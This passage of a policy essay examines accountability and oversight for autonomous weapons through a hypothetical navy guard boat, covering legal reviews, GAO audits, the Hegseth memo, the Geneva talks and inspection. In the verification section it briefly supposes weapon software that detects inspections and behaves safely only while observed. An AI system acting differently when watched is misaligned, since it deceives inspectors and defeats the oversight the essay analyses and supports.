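The table has no row for the boat because, although the boat helped cause the deaths, it had no knowledge in the sense that matters for blame and did not accept any risk.

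The senior officers are probably most at fault, because they knew that training did not match the updates and had months to correct this. The commander is also at fault if asking about changes was a normal precaution. The supervisor, whom newspapers would probably name first, had the least time and some of the worst information.

Small changes to the facts would alter this judgement. If the maintainers had given the commander a written warning before the watch, the commander would deserve most of the blame. If the supervisor had seen the crew hauling nets and done nothing, the supervisor would deserve much more of it. If the training had been current, the warnings clear and the supervisor alert, the boat might still have killed the fishermen through an error that the navy had measured and accepted. Nobody would then deserve punishment, but the navy would have chosen to take that risk, so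 it should explain the deaths to the families and compensate them.

### Moving the risk from sailors to fishermen

Replacing a crewed launch with the uncrewed boat takes the sailors out of danger, but the fishermen still face a risk they never agreed to. Simpson and Müller think the risk to the fishermen is a more important moral question than whether someone is to blame for every death. They require that the new weapon put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

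They test the idea with 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are likely. These are three of the policies they compare:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Some people lose | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Everyone gains, unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

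The second policy saves more lives than the first, but it does so by putting a million people in greater danger than before. The third benefits some people more than others and harms nobody. Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon is like the third policy, because it removes the danger to soldiers and reduces the danger to civilians.

On the earlier figures, a crewed launch would wrongly attack five fishing boats in 10,000 passes and the uncrewed boat would attack one, so the fishermen as a group are safer with the uncrewed boat. But some of them may be at greater risk. Suppose 100 of those passes are by vessels with an unusual hull, and that the uncrewed boat attacks 1 in 200 of these and 1 in 19,800 of the rest. The total is still one wrongful attack, but the crews with unusual hulls face ten times the risk they faced from the crewed launch. For them, the change is like the second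 policy. Simpson and Müller hold that those who impose a risk must be able to justify it to each person exposed to it, so the navy would have to correct this or keep the boat away from those crews.

The comparison also holds only if the navy would otherwise have sent a crewed launch. If the anchorage was so dangerous that the navy would have sent nobody and moved the supply ships elsewhere, the fishermen would have faced no risk from a guard. Cheap uncrewed boats make this situation more likely, because a navy can use them in places where it wouldn't risk its sailors.

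The second condition may be harder to meet. A gun that a sailor fires by remote control from a supply ship keeps the crew off the launch, as the autonomous boat does. If trials showed that the remote-controlled gun stopped as many attackers as the autonomous boat and wrongly attacked only 1 fishing boat in 20,000, the autonomous boat would be safer than the old launch but still twice as dangerous to fishermen as it needed to be.

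## Who accepts the remaining risk and who checks them

The person who decides whether the guard boat's remaining danger to fishermen is acceptable nearly always works for the organisation that wants the boat. In the American system, the people who buy weapons mostly make this decision. In the British system, duty holders make it, and they are usually in the chain of command. Even honest people in these positions can lean towards accepting the risk. An admiral who turns the boat down may soon lose a supply ship and have to explain why. If the admiral accepts the boat and it sinks a fishing vessel at night, the log may record the sinking as a successful attack, and the navy may never learn of the mistake.

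It is more realistic to let the navy decide and to give other people the power to examine, delay or expose its decisions. Giving the decision to outsiders wouldn't help much, because they don't know how badly the fleet needs the fuel and many couldn't get clearance to read the test results. Lawyers and testers inside the defence ministry are best placed to see the evidence but depend on the ministry for their careers, while auditors, legislators and foreign governments are more independent but see less.

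### What a legal review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds only the Protocol's parties, which include Britain, Russia and China but not the United States, Israel or India. The United States reviews its weapons anyway. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, date the practice to 1974 and note that a Pentagon directive on buying weapons now requires it.

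The article leaves each government to choose the reviewer and the standard of evidence, and doesn't require it to publish its conclusion. In practice a ministry's own lawyers usually rely on tests that the ministry or its supplier ran. They might conclude that the navy can lawfully use the guard boat in waters where testers have tried the ship recogniser, with a supervisor who can stop the gun. These conditions are the most useful part of the conclusion, if somebody passes them on to the commander.

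Such reviews slow armed forces down, which some experts welcome. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm peace research institute described legal review as one of the safety mechanisms built into how states acquire weapons. Civilian companies, by contrast, benefit from releasing an imperfect product quickly.

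### Reviewing software that changes every month

A review at the end of development suits a shell, which stays the same for decades. Wood and Hamilton argue that it suits machine learning badly, because testing one version can take longer than building the next. Suppose reviewers need 90 days and the boat's designers finish a new version every 30. By the time the reviewers approve version 1, version 4 is ready. If they find a fault instead, the designers may have to correct it in every version they have since built on version 1. The reviewers also can't safely assume that version 4 behaves like version 1, since a small change to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret.

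Wood and Hamilton want review to run alongside development. Armed forces would place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, where they could comment on a design while it was still easy to change. Before the boat's designers collect any pictures, an adviser might tell them that the software must recognise a crew that has surrendered. The same evidence would then serve the law-of-war review, the senior review under Directive 3000.09 and the testers.

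Wood and Hamilton's scheme would probably produce better weapons sooner, but it would do little to check the people who want them. Wood and Hamilton present it as an advantage that the scheme adds no oversight. Firms would consult the advisers only when they chose to, so a company that had fallen behind schedule could stop asking. An adviser would also find it awkward to condemn a feature they had suggested, so a different lawyer should do the final review. Wood and Hamilton want to keep that review, and they warn that many rules that look like red tape exist because of earlier accidents, some of them fatal.

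Someone also has to decide which updates are big enough to need a new review. Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a Pentagon guide, reproduces the directive's rule that a variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The update that made the boat keep tracking vessels that turn away would arguably need one, unless the boat was exempt from senior review as a defensive weapon.

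The combined effect of many small updates is harder to catch. If each monthly update raises the rate at which the software mislabels fishing boats by 10%, no single update looks substantial, but after 12 of them the rate is about 3.1 times what it was (1.1^12). Officials who compare each version only with the previous one will never order a review. The directive rightly sets the approved version as the baseline, but this only helps if somebody keeps measuring variants against it. Tradewind AI explains that the toolkit makes the decision maker, the commander and the warfighter responsible for assessing risk throughout an AI system's life. All of them belong to the department that wants the system to work, and all have other duties.

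### What auditors found in ten Pentagon projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, has examined whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance on responsible AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI project each. Officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO's summaries of the projects cover the period up to March 2026. The projects included automatic target recognition as well as tools that aren't weapons.

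The guidance is a set of six "tenets" from a 2021 memo, which cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. The official who directed the review told NPR that the memo was not a formal instruction, but that the department had signalled that people should follow it.

| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of the AI's outputs after fielding | Seven expected it, three didn't know |
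| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said their project had none |
| A body to oversee AI | Nine had set one up or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

The answers from the three officials who didn't know about monitoring are the most worrying for a weapon like the guard boat. If nobody monitors the boats after fielding, nobody will find out that the error rate has tripled. These answers don't rule out monitoring, though. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the official who answered may not have been the one who would arrange it.

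A project team that has identified risks may be doing better than one that hasn't, because military AI with no operational risks would be remarkable. Some of the four teams that reported no risks may not have looked for any yet.

GAO warns that its ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%.

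*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April. The council where different parts of the department discuss these problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four of those parts told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) they had run into difficulties during that time that more collaboration might have eased. The office responsible blamed competing work, including guidance on generative AI, and expected to leave the vacant posts unfilled during a reorganisation.

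That office also has two jobs that can conflict. The Chief Digital and AI Officer leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI and oversees whether people adopt it responsibly. Until August 2025 the officer reported to the deputy secretary of defence, but now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. The department sees little conflict, because it thinks responsible AI speeds adoption by giving users confidence. GAO broadly agrees, and they are probably right about most projects. But if a test suggested that the boat should stay in port for another three months, speed and confidence would conflict, and the same office would be responsible for both.

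Even willing overseers may lack the information and tools they need. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports an Air Force complaint, made in reply to the survey, that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. The Marine Corps told GAO that the department's tools for responsible AI weren't available on classified systems, where much weapons work takes place.

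GAO can recommend changes but can't order them. It asked the Pentagon to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

An earlier audit of weapons testing met more resistance. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO compared the Pentagon's rules with the practices of companies that develop complicated products quickly. These companies involve testers early, test repeatedly and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's rules for the programmes that take most of its weapons budget largely omit these practices. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Navy declined to require that test plans formally include continuing user feedback, because its policy already directs programmes to work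 with fleet operators. For the guard boat, those users are the supervisors, who would be the first to notice that the screen makes fishing nets hard to see.

### Counting delay as a danger

The Pentagon's leaders have a good argument for going faster, because a weapon protects nobody while it is under review. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as people intended. His memo of 28 September 2026 applies this reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. It bars repeat safety reviews unless there has been a material change and sets a goal of finishing legal reviews within ten days.

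Other clauses put pressure on the people who approve weapons. If an official hasn't acted on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials should grant interim approval while they finish the paperwork, ExecutiveGov reports. A corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, tells officials to record every delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

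The memo responds to a real threat, as unauthorised drones keep appearing over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safeguards, which should improve safety as well as speed because reviewers at one base will be able to see what went wrong at another. The memo doesn't change the rules on using these weapons or authorise anyone to compromise public safety.

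A rough calculation for the guard boat shows that delay can matter as much as the memo implies. Suppose that new software would miss 1 attacker in 50, where the old software misses 1 in 5, and that ten attackers come every 125 days. A 30-day review then lets through an average of about 0.43 extra attackers. Suppose also that the new software has a 5% chance of hiding a fault that would cause ten wrongful attacks, and that the review would certainly find it. The review prevents an average of 0.5 wrongful attacks, so it is barely worth the wait if the navy considers a wrongful attack as bad as letting an attacker through. A ten-day review that found the fault only half the time would do slightly better, preventing an average of 0.25 wrongful attacks and letting through about 0.14 extra attackers.

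But if the chance of a hidden fault is 10%, the longer review is clearly better. To choose sensibly between the two, a navy needs a rough idea of how often reviews find serious faults, which it could get by counting what its past reviews found. Weighing the two kinds of harm equally is also a moral judgement. Attackers who get through kill sailors and wrongful attacks kill fishermen, but only the sailors are represented among the people making the decision.

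The memo also treats officials' mistakes unevenly. An official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation, and the refusal is recorded as a risk. Published accounts of the memo describe no matching record for an official who approves a weapon too soon. Officials will try to avoid the mistakes they know their superiors count. The Pentagon could easily correct this by recording in the same file any early approvals that led to accidents.

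For a gun that hasn't changed, the rule against repeating safety reviews only prevents unnecessary work. For the guard boat, the rule's effect depends on whether officials treat new software as a new configuration. If they do, the boat needs a new safety review every month, and if they don't, a dangerous update can go to sea under an old approval. Somebody outside the programme should decide, because the programme's staff will nearly always have a deadline.

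An incident in Texas in February 2026 shows what can happen when people use a weapon without consulting an outside authority. According to *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, border officers at Fort Bliss used a laser lent by the Pentagon to shoot down metallic party balloons that they mistook for drug cartels' drones. Nobody had coordinated the shooting with the Federal Aviation Administration, which soon afterwards temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. A safety review of the laser alone might have found nothing wrong, since the officers misidentified the balloons and failed to call the regulator.

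*Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) describes an agreement that American agencies signed in November. An aviation regulator is a promising check on a weapon because the regulator's main concern is the safety of the people in the aircraft. No regulator in the discussion represents the fishermen at the anchorage.

### Parliament and Congress

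Early in its 2023 inquiry into AI in weapons, a House of Lords committee heard from Charles Ovink, of the United Nations' disarmament office, that no method had clearly proved effective for testing less predictable, more adaptive systems. Two runs of the same test might give different results, and the weapon might change again after deployment, so those checking the risk might have little reliable evidence to examine. These problems apply more to weapons that keep learning at sea than to the guard boat.

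*Proceed with Caution*, the committee's final report of December 2023, called for Parliament to be at the centre of decisions about autonomous weapons and warned ministers not to use secrecy to avoid accountability. The government's refusal to adopt an official definition makes parliamentary scrutiny harder. If a member of Parliament asks how many autonomous weapons Britain owns, a minister using a much narrower definition can truthfully answer "none". Members would learn more by asking which weapons can select and attack a target after launch without further human action, and who accepted the risk of each.

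The UK Ministry of Defence publishes an account of its own work in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report from its Responsible AI Senior Officers. The report treats good governance as fundamental to a culture of responsible AI that society can accept. Parliament can use such reports to question ministers, but the officers who write them work for the ministry and choose what to include. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, could put GAO's questions to the ministry. It would be particularly useful to learn how many project leaders know whether anyone will monitor their systems after fielding.

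Congress can go further than Parliament usually does, because it writes detailed rules into the annual defence bill. The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would put the senior review of autonomous weapons into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting Directive 3000.09. The Arms Control Association reports that Democrats wrote most of the language and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, so its supporters evidently see the rules as a condition for using these weapons widely. It would also forbid using autonomy or AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

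Under the draft bill, the Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. GAO's audit illustrates the problem with assigning duties without the staff to carry them out. The responsible AI division had a plan with 64 tasks but seven vacant positions. Congress had apparently not settled the final bill by early December.

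Legislators also depend on what the armed forces tell them. Military Times reports that on 21 September 2026 three Democratic senators wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies had put the adoption of AI and "experimentation" ahead of governance. Such letters can easily go without a public answer, as the one about the Minab school did. Conditions on funding are harder to ignore. Congress could, for example, pay for five guard boats and withhold the funds for another 45 until the test director had reported on the first five.

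### Two more years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Their five-day review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026.

A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a deadline of one year. Russia wouldn't accept negotiations of any kind, and reportedly said that its delegation had no instructions to agree to them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the United States as Russia's partner in weakening the text. Both governments have long argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Løvold plainly favours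 a treaty, but the sequence of drafts in this account is specific enough to show how the majority lost ground:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
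| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A group of government experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The UN's secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and cited an October UN resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. That resolution may matter more than the new mandate, because Russia and the United States can each still block a binding text in 2028. States that want a treaty could negotiate it outside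 the conference, though perhaps without the countries that build many of the weapons.

The conference settled nothing about testing, training or any other stage of a weapon's life, and Løvold reports that the instrument has no clear content yet. Friday's draft would have had states "articulate measures" to strengthen how they apply existing law, and duties to test weapons and train their users would have fitted there. The experts can start from older, non-binding wording. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, under which risk assessment and safeguards should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying these weapons. Their experts agreed in 2023 that states must comply with the law throughout a weapon's life cycle and should, when necessary, limit its targets and how long and where it operates, and train its operators.

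If the new instrument made these sentences binding, a navy could satisfy most of them with one trial and one training course. The guard boat's commander had taken a course, but it was out of date. A more useful clause would require new tests and training whenever an update changed how a weapon responds to people it might encounter. Russia and the United States would probably resist that much detail, and each state would still judge its own tests.

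### Whether one state could check another's evidence

Arms inspectors can count missiles and measure tanks, but they can't tell by looking whether a weapon is autonomous. A remotely controlled guard boat and one that selects its own targets may have the same hull, gun and cameras, and an operator may be able to switch between the two modes once the inspectors leave. If inspectors watched a demonstration in which 300 different fishing boats passed safely, they could conclude only that the error rate was probably below 1 in 100 in that day's weather. A dishonest government could also load software that detects an inspection and makes the boat operate safely until it is over. Volkswagen used similar software in diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution during them.

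A government can have an honest reason for secrecy, because the evidence that would reassure a neutral expert would also help an enemy. A good safety case for the guard boat would record that it mislabels vessels in heavy rain and that testers once fooled it with a fishing net, and no navy will send that to a rival. But states could share some things with less risk.

| What a state could share | What others would learn | What would stay unproved |
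|---|---|---|
| Its review procedure, including what triggers a new review | Whether anyone outside the programme has a say | Whether officials follow the procedure |
| Reports of wrongful attacks | Which mistakes the state admits | How many it never noticed |
| Test results, with close allies only | The error rate in stated conditions | How the next version will behave |
| A sealed record of each watch | Whether anyone altered the log afterwards | Whether the log was accurate and complete |

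To create a sealed record, the navy would run the boat's log through a standard program after each watch. The program produces a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single entry. The navy gives the hash to a neutral body but keeps the log secret. If a fishing vessel sinks, the navy shows investigators the log, and they calculate the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has edited the log since the watch, but the boat's sensors may still have recorded an attack craft where there was a trawler. The navy could also refuse to open the log, though it would then have to explain why.

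Allies could go further and test each other's software. Suppose an allied navy has its own launches at the anchorage and wants to know how safe they are from the guard boat. It could run the boat's ship recogniser on 3,000 of its own pictures, each of a different friendly or civilian vessel, and report only the number of errors. Zero errors would support an error rate below about 1 in 1,000 for vessels and conditions like those in the pictures. Neither navy would have to hand over its pictures or its software. The ally would need to repeat the test with new pictures after each software update.

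Rivals won't do this for each other, but they could warn the people in danger. In 1907 states agreed that a navy laying certain sea mines must notify shipowners of the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. A navy could publish the guard boat's operating area and hours on the same terms. Fishermen could then decide whether to stay away without having to trust the navy's error rates, although an attacker would also learn where and when the boat operates.
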